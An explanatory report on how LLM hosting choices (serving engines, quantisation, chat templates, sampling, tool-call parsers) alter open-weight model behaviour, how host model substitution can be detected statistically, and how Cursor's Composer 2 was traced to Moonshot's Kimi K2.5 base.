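To answer a request, a host has to load the weights into a serving engine, the program that performs the model's calculations. It also has to arrange the conversation in the format the model learned in training, decide how to sample each token, limit the length of the answer and convert tool calls into a form other software can use. Customers rarely see these choices.

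Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the engine alone can affect a model's results. They ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, hardware and sampling settings the same. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference implementation, but 61.9% on Ollama, an engine that many people use on their own computers.

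Most of that gap came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It put an extra start-of-text marker in front of every prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The penalty is bad for maths because solutions have to repeat the same numbers, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap of 16.6 points, so they must overlap.

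**Number precision** is a more familiar possible cause of differences between hosts. Hosts can save memory by quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. The effect on accuracy varies by model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved 20.4% of a set of harder maths problems at full precision and 15.2% with 8-bit weights, while the 70-billion-parameter version lost no accuracy. Low precision is sometimes the developer's choice rather than the host's. According to *Kimi K2.6*, the description Moonshot AI published with that model, the model's weights use 4-bit integers from the start.

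A host's stated precision also does not fully predict how its service behaves. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, compared four hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that one, Novita, was distinguishable from the reference despite its ordinary 8-bit label.

Even at the same precision, two engines can get different results because they add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101. Such differences are tiny in a real model, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it produces, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. When Pape and colleagues changed individual optimisations of this kind, scores rose or fell by up to about 3.5 points.

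Wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the strange Kimi scores that users reported, according to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's announcement of its 2026 test. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 in the reasoning mode of its own service.

A host can also ignore a setting the customer has chosen. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a difficult school maths exam, through a range of hosts, always requesting high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and updated them five days later.

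| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's lower score came from its serving software, not the weights. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's servers had been running an old version of the engine vLLM, which ignored the effort setting and used medium effort for every request. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to match the leaders. A customer could have seen that Azure scored lower, but would have needed Microsoft to explain why.

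Length limits mainly affect hard problems. Moonshot lets Kimi K2.6 write up to 98,304 tokens when scoring it on the same exam. If a host stopped the model at 32,000, the customer would get unfinished reasoning and no answer on the problems that need the most work. A test with short answers would not reveal the limit.

Tool calls also depend on a chat template and a parser. The operator's program sends a list of available tools with each request, and the template inserts this list into the text that the model continues. The model writes its call as text, which the parser turns into a structured instruction. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, point out that inserting the list and parsing the call both happen outside the weights.

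The researchers sent the same kind of request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, without running them, while llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned an answer. vLLM refused the request until the researchers changed its launch settings, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text. The researchers' harness recorded each of Ollama's refusals as a turn in which the model made no call, so a careless analyst would have scored both models at 0%. A mismatched parser can leave even less evidence. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes setups in which the server reports success and returns an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had not called a tool.

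### Moonshot's test of its competitors

The K2 Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released in 2025, checks a host's tool calls against those of Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation of a testing library that includes it, the main measures are schema accuracy and trigger similarity. Schema accuracy is the share of calls that fit the format the tool requires. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. It uses the F1 score,

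$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and $R$ is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. If a host makes 100 calls, 80 of which match, and misses another 20 that Moonshot's service made, both shares are 0.8 and so is the score.

The rough pass mark is 0.73. Requiring a perfect score would be unreasonable, because a model that samples its tokens at random will not make the same decision every time, even on one server. Moonshot's own results show slight variation of this kind. In 4,000 requests, its standard service made 1,286 tool calls and its Turbo service made 1,301. Neither produced any format errors.

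With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot expanded the test into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six checks.

| Check | What it isolates | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings | none; a host must pass to continue |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | How the host prepares varied images for the model | 78.8 |
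| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Timing and format of tool calls | none given with the other scores |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks carried out with tools | none given; test not public |

Running the checks in this order narrows down the cause of a bad result. If a host enforces the right settings and handles images well but does badly on AIME, the fault probably affects long outputs. A low AIME score can't distinguish a cache bug from too much rounding, because either can spoil a long answer. Outsiders can run only five of the checks, because the coding test needs a protected environment that Moonshot has not released.

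A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run costs $480. A host can easily afford this before it launches a model, but a small operator would probably not repeat it every week for each of its hosts.

Moonshot has an interest in the results because it competes with the hosts it tests to sell access to Kimi. In the 2025 announcement, it also promoted its own service, citing an outside evaluation by Andon Labs that had found the service had a major advantage in tool calls. This doesn't make the test wrong, and a host that gets a bad result can check it because most of the test is open source. But the test uses Moonshot's service as the standard for correct behaviour, and that service includes software that Moonshot did not publish with the weights. An engineer who used the test on vLLM found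 that this software matters a good deal.

### Tracing the missing tool calls in vLLM

vLLM is an open-source engine that many hosts use. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer describes running the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 and getting 218 valid tool calls, about 17% of the number from Moonshot's standard service. Most of the other calls were missing rather than malformed. vLLM registered only 248 calls in total, and just 30 of them had format errors.

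The engineer first suspected the code that applies the chat template, and tested this by bypassing that code. Kimi's template can also run as a separate program, so the engineer used it to produce the finished prompt and sent that to a simpler vLLM interface, which passes text to the model unchanged. Most of the failures disappeared, although the weights, the engine and the requests were the same. This ruled out the weights as the cause and suggested that the problem was in how vLLM prepared its prompts.

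A correct prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM had left the marker out, so the model continued with plain text after the user's message instead of replying. Two design choices, each reasonable, caused the omission. For security, vLLM passes a template only the parameters that the template's code names explicitly. Moonshot's code accepted the parameter that adds the marker through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM discarded it without a warning. Moonshot fixed this by naming the parameter, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard parameters through.

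A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. The message that accompanies a call often has no text. vLLM converted such a message into a list containing an empty piece of text, and Kimi's template, which could handle only plain text, inserted the list into the prompt as literal code. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

vLLM's parser caused the remaining trouble. Kimi labels its calls in the style "functions.search:2", and the parser took the text after the full stop as the tool's name. Sometimes the model wrote only "search:2", and without a full stop to split at, the parser failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to copy labels from earlier in the conversation, which may come from another system with a different style. Moonshot's own service renames old labels before the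 model receives them, so its customers never encounter the problem.

| Layer | Change | Reported effect | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template: missing marker | Name the parameter that adds it | Bypassing vLLM's template code had removed most failures | Moonshot; vLLM for a safeguard |
| Chat template: empty messages | Accept lists as well as plain text | No separate figure | Moonshot |
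| Tool-call parser | Rename old labels; tolerate small deviations | No separate figure; the template fixes also made bad labels rarer | Hosts and operators; vLLM |
| Choice of tool | Block tools that the request does not offer | Not yet available in vLLM | vLLM, with Moonshot's help |

After Moonshot updated its files, the engineer repeated the test and got 1,007 valid calls, more than four times as many as before. That figure comes from the results table; the figure in the accompanying text is 971. The F1 score was 0.836. The post also lists an overall success rate of 99.925%, but this is the share of requests that vLLM completed (3,997 of 4,000). The first run also completed 3,997, even though most of the tool calls were missing.

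Another 318 calls, almost a quarter of the total, still failed the format check. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool, such as an image generator, that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools. The weights therefore contribute to the error, and a host that runs them exactly as published, without a similar component, could still do worse than Moonshot.

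The explanation of the missing marker is very strong because it identifies the component, its version and when the fault appears, and is based on a test that changed little besides the suspect code. The case for the other fixes is weaker because the post gives totals only for the start and the end. Running the 4,000 requests again after each fix would have shown how much each one contributed.

The fixes also created a new way for hosts to differ. Moonshot stores the template alongside the weights, and a host that downloaded Kimi K2 before the update has the same weights with the old template. An operator should therefore ask for the exact revision of the files as well as the model's name.

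### Comparing two services by their answers

The engineer could trace the fault because vLLM's code is public and the weights were available. A host's customer usually receives only text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how to use that text to test whether two services' answers come from the same distribution.

The customer sends both services the same prompts several times and counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If the services run the same model in the same way, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers about as much as it resembles its own service's. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $N$ answers $p_i$ from one service and $N$ answers $q_i$ from the other, it is

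$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i \neq j} k(p_i,p_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} k(q_i,q_j)\Big] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(p_i,q_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of matching positions, or zero if the two answers belong to different prompts.

Suppose one service completes a sentence with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the other with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Each service's two answers match in two positions. The four pairs across services match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

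To find out whether 3 is unusually large, the customer shuffles the answers between the services and calculates the statistic again. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give 3, 0 and −3. The real grouping has the highest value, but chance alone would produce that one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference between the services. With hundreds of answers, there are enough groupings to detect a real difference.

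In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught about three in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine hosts that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at no more than a dollar per test. They compared each service with Meta's weights at two levels of precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock failed several, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed all of them.

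Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, one of the hosts that passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host received the results before publication. This connection, like Moonshot's interest in its verifier, is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. The researchers released the code.

Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from a different company. This distance doesn't prove that Perplexity swapped the model. The version's answers varied less than those from Meta's weights, and a different sampling setting could also cause that.

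### Honest hosts that fail the test

Later research showed that this kind of test can miss a host that swaps the model for only some requests and can wrongly flag a host that runs the right model with unusual settings.

Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, the MMD test detected the mixture no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. They also showed that looking for identical answers does not work, because even at a temperature of zero, none of 100 answers from commercial hosts exactly matched those from a local copy.

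*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that relies on a local copy of the model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester gets one answer per prompt from the host and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks the host's answer among the local ones using the local model's probabilities. If both run the same model in the same way, the ranks are evenly spread over many prompts. The prompts can look like normal traffic, which makes it hard for a dishonest host to recognise the test and treat it differently.

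A host can change a model's output without changing its weights, for example by adding its own system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that such prompts can lead text-based tests to flag honest hosts. Parikh (2026) reports in *Forty Questions* that they found false alarm rates of 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank test when a prompt was added. Wang and colleagues' own method compares which tools a model calls, because added prompts affect this much less.

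*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for honest variation between hosts by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and raising the alarm threshold until few of them trigger it. The configurations differ in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision. At that threshold, with 200 requests, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a host that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. The allowance is still necessary to avoid false alarms. The company had previously found that one model developer's own service applies a strong penalty for repeated words, and if none of the legitimate configurations included penalties, the test would flag the developer for serving its own model.

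API-TAIL's own statistic measures how surprising each answer is for the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the model's average surprise at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to averaging zero. This removes most of the effect of a host's settings, which shift all the answers' scores together. A substitute model produces a few answers that remain very surprising after this adjustment, so the tester counts the answers that score above 3.

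With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method did worst when an older Qwen model replaced a newer one. It detected this substitution 69% of the time under ordinary user settings when an outside host supplied the older model's answers, but never when the answers came from the developer's own platform. The way a company hosts a model can therefore hide a substitution as well as look like one.

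### A Kimi service that resembled an older Kimi

All these tests compare complete services, so a positive result means only that something differs, which could be the weights, the precision, the template, a hidden prompt, a sampling setting or a bug. A Kimi service in Parikh's October 2026 audit shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a difference.

Parikh asked models everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and told them to reply with one word. Most models give common answers, but each also gives some distinctive ones, such as "petrichor" where others say "lavender". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. Parikh then used OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, to test 96 services covering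 13 open-weight models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 services matched the model they advertised.

One of the other four advertised Kimi K2.5, but its answers looked like those of the older Kimi K2. It also charged for 19 more input tokens per message than other Kimi K2.5 hosts, which suggested a hidden system prompt. To test whether such a prompt explained the answers, Parikh sent a system prompt with each request. The surplus fell to one token, so the hidden prompt was apparently gone, but the answers still looked like Kimi K2's.

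Parikh then noticed that the suspicious host's model answered without reasoning, while the other hosts' models reasoned every time. With reasoning switched off, three of the four other Kimi K2.5 hosts were also identified as Kimi K2. (The fourth returned its reasoning as the reply, so Parikh could not score it.) The suspicious host may therefore have been running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, or it may have been running Kimi K2 under the newer name. The one-word answers can't distinguish the two, but Parikh considers the first explanation more likely.

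An operator could also explicitly request reasoning. Kimi K2 is not a reasoning model, so a response with a long chain of reasoning probably did not come from the older model. A direct answer would not show which model responded, because the host might have ignored the setting, as Azure did with gpt-oss.

The case against another host was much stronger. Its "Llama 4 Maverick" gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, and when Parikh asked who had made it, it named Google in two of three replies. Models also split text into tokens in different ways, and on three test messages the host charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Those are exactly Gemma 4's counts, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. It is hard to see how settings alone could explain all three kinds of evidence. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit version of Llama, but did not explain the token counts.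 By 20 October the service had disappeared from OpenRouter.

Parikh could not resolve the remaining two cases. One was Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2, which resembled a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. Mistral may have served the newer model under the old name, or a fixed prefix of 12 tokens may have changed the answers. The two models divide text into tokens in the same way, so the billed token counts could not distinguish them.

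Services often differed even when they matched their advertised model. Of 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning for practically every question, three never used it, and one used it 38% of the time. An operator that switched between these hosts could get noticeably different answers from the same weights.

Secure hardware could settle more of these disputes. Cai and colleagues describe chips that can certify which weights and serving software they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. But the host has to install the system and let customers check the certificates, which hosts with something to hide have little reason to do.

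Without such certificates, an operator should start with the explanations that are easiest to test. It can compare billed tokens across hosts, send its own system prompt, set the temperature and reasoning settings explicitly, and see whether the difference disappears. If it does, the last thing the operator changed is the likely cause. If not, the operator can run the published weights on rented machines and vary the precision and the chat template one at a time, though for a model as large as Kimi K2 this costs far more than running a few hundred test questions.

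As with the hiring tool, the operator also needs samples from the right date. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service can drift even when nobody has substituted a model. The test by Gao and colleagues can use a host's own earlier answers as the reference, so an operator that saves a few hundred answers when it approves a system can later check whether the service still behaves the same way.

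## Cursor's coding model, built on another company's open weights

Some people use Moonshot's open weights without knowing it, because any company can train them further and sell the result under a new name. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its programming tool, did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and released the result as Composer 2, a model for that tool. A business whose programmers use Composer 2 is the operator. If the model misbehaves, the operator needs to know whether the fault was already in Kimi K2.5 or came from Cursor's training, but at launch Cursor had not told it that Kimi was involved.

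### How the base model came to light

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good solutions to practice tasks. A specialist could infer that Composer 2 had started from an earlier model, but the post did not name that model, which might have been Cursor's own.

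A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that displays what other software sends over the network. The request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports the same name but places it in the server's reply. Cursor soon blocked this kind of inspection for Composer 2, as it had for Composer 1.5, so customers had only a short time to see the name themselves.

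The name was strong evidence but not proof, because a server can run different weights from those its label suggests. Both companies then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot said in a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. Rush's later post on Cursor's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Moonshot benefits from the credit, but Cursor had little reason to admit this if it was untrue.

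### The licence and the host

Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, with one added condition. According to a reader who quoted the condition on Hacker News, a commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) puts Cursor's reported revenue at over $2 billion a year. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, so on a plain reading Cursor should have displayed the name to every user.

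But Moonshot also said Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Using a host does not by itself remove the attribution requirement, but a separate contract could have replaced the public terms. VentureBeat says Cursor may not originally have met the requirement, but only someone who has read the contract can settle that.

As well as storing the weights, Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted practice tasks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). These copies ran on machines in the United States and Europe, while Cursor calculated the updates. After each training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so the finished model may still differ greatly from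 Kimi.

### What a company using Cursor could find out

On launch day, a customer could have asked Cursor in writing which base model Composer 2 used, and refused to buy without an answer. Testing would have been much harder because the customer did not have the weights, and VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no indication in the launch materials that the model was available outside Cursor. The customer therefore could not run Composer 2 in another harness to see whether a fault came from the model or the surrounding software.

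After the disclosure, customers knew the base model and the outline of the training, but not what the training data contained. The same is true of Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May on the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for its additional pretraining and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) as undisclosed. Moonshot's release is also incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* found the finished weights but no training code and no separate weights from an earlier stage, so outsiders cannot compare Kimi K2.5 with the model as it was before Moonshot's own later training.

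Some operators need to know the name of the base model even if the model behaves perfectly. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported in April 2026 that two committees of the US House of Representatives had asked Anysphere about its choice of models and its communications with Chinese suppliers. The committees' November report recommended prohibiting Chinese-developed models in work on federal contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, and Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing such models out. If that recommendation became law, a federal contractor would have to know which models its programmers' tools were built on. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* adds that the Trump administration is reportedly considering making American companies disclose their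 use of Chinese models. Customers would then learn the base model's name, as they could from an AI bill of materials (a list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system), but not the reason for any particular behaviour.

### What Cursor's training added

Robinson said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model. That share is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour each company is responsible for. Composer 2's general knowledge probably comes mostly from the Kimi base. Its tendency to finish the items on its to-do lists may come more from Cursor's training, which penalised it for leaving them undone.

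Cursor's benchmark scores are more informative, because Cursor ran both models in its own harness.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | none |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes in several languages) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 |

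The 25.3-point gain on CursorBench is good evidence that Cursor's training made the model much better at the work Cursor cares about. But Cursor trained Composer 2 in this harness, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tools. The bug-fixing test shows how much the harness could matter. Kimi scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's report, almost as much as the 8.6-point gap between Kimi and Composer 2. Cursor's report calls the two models' performance on this test similar, which fits Moonshot's figure for Kimi better than Cursor's own.

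The scores also cannot show what the same training would have done to a different base. Cursor also considered DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi came first on only one of three tests, a quiz on coding knowledge, where it scored 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong in general and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored tests of long coding tasks because reinforcement learning can drastically change performance on them.

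In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during it. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore depended on the earlier training, so an engineer cannot assign each stage a fixed contribution to the model's performance and add the contributions up.

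### Why the finished model does not reveal the division

*AI Supply Chains* gives this difficulty a formal definition. It treats a supply chain as a graph in which each component $v$ results from an operation $h_v$ on the components that feed directly into it. For Composer 2, $h_v$ is Cursor's training. Let $H$ be the full list of operations that produced $v$ and everything upstream of it, and let $B(H)$ be the behaviour of $v$ that results. The chain is non-modular when two different lists lead to the same behaviour:

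$$H \neq H' \quad\text{but}\quad B(H) = B(H')$$

Suppose Composer 2 writes a comment above half of the functions it creates. Kimi may have done so for 20% of functions, and Cursor's training raised the figure, or Kimi may have done so for 80%, and the training lowered it. The finished model would behave the same either way, but a customer who dislikes the comments would have more reason to complain to Cursor in the first case.

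Taken literally, the definition covers almost every chain. In the hiring tool, one service could double a score and the next could halve it, leaving the result the same as if neither had changed it. But the employer can save the score that passes between the two services. Composer 2 has no such intermediate result, because Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all the parameters and Kimi is no longer a separate part of the model. Kimi's original weights are still available, though, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and find out whether the starting figure was 20% or 80%.

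### An upstream choice that limits fine-tuning

A base can also restrict what later training can achieve, even when the finished model no longer has the trait that the base's developer gave it. *AI Supply Chains* studies this with fairness constraints. The theory treats a base model as a weighted sum of features, $f_p(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)\,w_i$, and fine-tuning as choosing new weights $r_i$ for the same features. It then derives

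$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5 \;\le\; \|r\| \;\le\; \eta_v\,C_6$$

$\varepsilon_p$ measures how much the base's output depends on an attribute that its developer wanted it to ignore, such as sex, and $\varepsilon_v$ measures the same dependence after fine-tuning. $\eta_v$ measures how much the output still depends on a second attribute, which the downstream developer wants the model to ignore. $\|r\|$ is the overall size of the new weights. If the downstream developer undoes the first constraint, $\varepsilon_v$ rises, which raises the lower limit. Keeping $\eta_v$ small lowers the upper limit. The downstream developer can therefore undo the constraint but has less room to meet its own goal. The formula does not give the amount of accuracy lost, because $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the models' weights and features.

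To measure the cost, the researchers used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The model had to name the type of bird, and the background served as the sensitive attribute. The researchers started from ResNet18, a small image network that already knew general images, and trained it on one part of the data to make the base. They then fine-tuned only its last layer on another part. Both stages minimised

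$$\text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{unfairness}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 25.6. They used three definitions of unfairness. Demographic parity compares how often the model answers "water bird" for each background. Equalised false positive rates compare how often it wrongly gives the positive answer, and equalised odds compare both false and true positives. The researchers repeated the base training with 20 random starting points and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

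For each base model, the researchers plotted the best accuracy that fine-tuning could reach at each level of unfairness. Stronger fairness constraints on the base model worsened this trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The kind of fairness they required of the base model mattered more than the kind they required during fine-tuning, and using the same kind at both stages brought no consistent advantage.

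The trade-off was sharper for demographic parity than for false positive rates, partly because of the mix of pictures. Water birds made up two-thirds of the pictures with water backgrounds but half of those with land backgrounds, so a model that named every bird correctly would still have a demographic parity gap of about 17 percentage points. Its false positive rate would be zero for both backgrounds, so fairness by that measure does not conflict with accuracy.

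This is solid evidence that an upstream choice can limit a downstream developer, because the researchers varied the base systematically and kept the type of data the same to rule out other causes. It is weaker evidence about Composer 2, because fine-tuning the last layer can only reweight features the base already computes, whereas Cursor changed every parameter and could have created new features. The researchers expect other design choices to have similar effects, but they tested only fairness.

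### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fynn didn't need a statistical test because Cursor had left the base model's name in the request. If a supplier hides the name, an investigator can compare the two models' weights or answers, or look for a fingerprint that only models derived from the base should have.

**Comparing weights** gives the strongest evidence but requires both sets. Anyone can download Kimi's, but only Cursor, its host or an auditor they let in could use Composer 2's. A simple measure is the cosine similarity between matching blocks of weights. For two unrelated random blocks of a million weights, chance typically produces a similarity of about 0.001. If further training adds a change $c$ times as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity falls to

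$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

The similarity is still 0.71 when the change is as large as the original, and it falls to 0.10, a hundred times what chance would produce, when the change is ten times as large. This trace is therefore very hard to erase through ordinary training.

Deliberate disguise is easier, because a company can reorder a network's internal units, together with their connections, without changing any of its answers. The matching blocks then no longer line up, and the measured similarity can drop to almost zero until the tester works out which units correspond. Two independent models may also share some structure, because real weights are not random. The tester should therefore measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated before treating 0.01 as proof.

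Cursor may have better evidence of Composer 2's origin than any similarity score. Cursor reports that the hosting clusters rebuilt each new version of the model from a chain of recorded changes. If Cursor kept that chain and its earlier checkpoints, an auditor could replay the changes and check whether they lead from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.

**Comparing answers** requires only the ability to question both models, so it is the realistic option for most operators. But fine-tuning is meant to change answers, so similarity fades fastest on the tasks it covered. A coding model's answers to questions about smells or holidays may resemble the base model's more than its answers to programming problems do. Cursor's system prompt can also affect the answers, and the operator cannot remove it.

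Parikh's one-word questions had an error rate of 7.5% for recognising a known model, and a heavily retrained descendant is harder to recognise. The test also confused Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K2, so this kind of test may identify the right family but the wrong model. A model can also resemble Kimi because its developer trained it on Kimi's answers, without using any of Kimi's weights.

Checking a model against many possible ancestors also raises the chance of a false match. If a test wrongly reports a match for 5% of unrelated models, and an operator checks 20 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. To keep that chance near 5%, the operator would need a stricter test that wrongly matches only about one in 400 unrelated models.

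**Planted fingerprints** are secret questions to which the base's developer trains the model to give peculiar answers before release. Testing a suspected descendant takes only a few queries, but only someone who knows the questions can do it. Suppose there are ten questions, an unrelated model would give each expected answer once in 1,000 tries, and the tester requires three matches. The chance of a false accusation is then about one in eight million. Missing a real descendant is much more likely, because further training can overwrite the answers:

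| Chance that each planted answer survives | Chance that the test finds the descendant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 10% | 7% |

These figures assume that each answer survives independently of the others, but one round of training may erase them all, and a filter on the product's output could hide any that remain. A positive result is therefore far more informative than a negative one. A supplier of such a test should say how often the test misses descendants that have had as much extra training as Composer 2.

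Accidental identifying marks require no planning, but they are easier to misread than deliberate ones. Ferra.ru's *В США ИИ-стартапы заподозрили в разработке своего ИИ на основе китайских моделей*, a Russian report, describes how users came to suspect that the first Composer and a rival's model had a Chinese base, because traces of reasoning appeared in Chinese. The suspected base was GLM-4.6. But a model can pick up Chinese from its training data, whoever made the base, so the traces justified asking Cursor about the base but were weak evidence of who supplied it.

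The way a model splits text into tokens usually lasts longer, because a model with a new vocabulary has to relearn the numbers attached to each token. If a tool displays token counts, a customer can send two messages of different lengths and check whether the difference between their counts matches the difference given by the suspected base's tokeniser. Using the difference removes the effect of any fixed system prompt. A match points to a family of models at most, since several versions often share a vocabulary and any developer can copy a public one.

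### From descent to the cause of a behaviour

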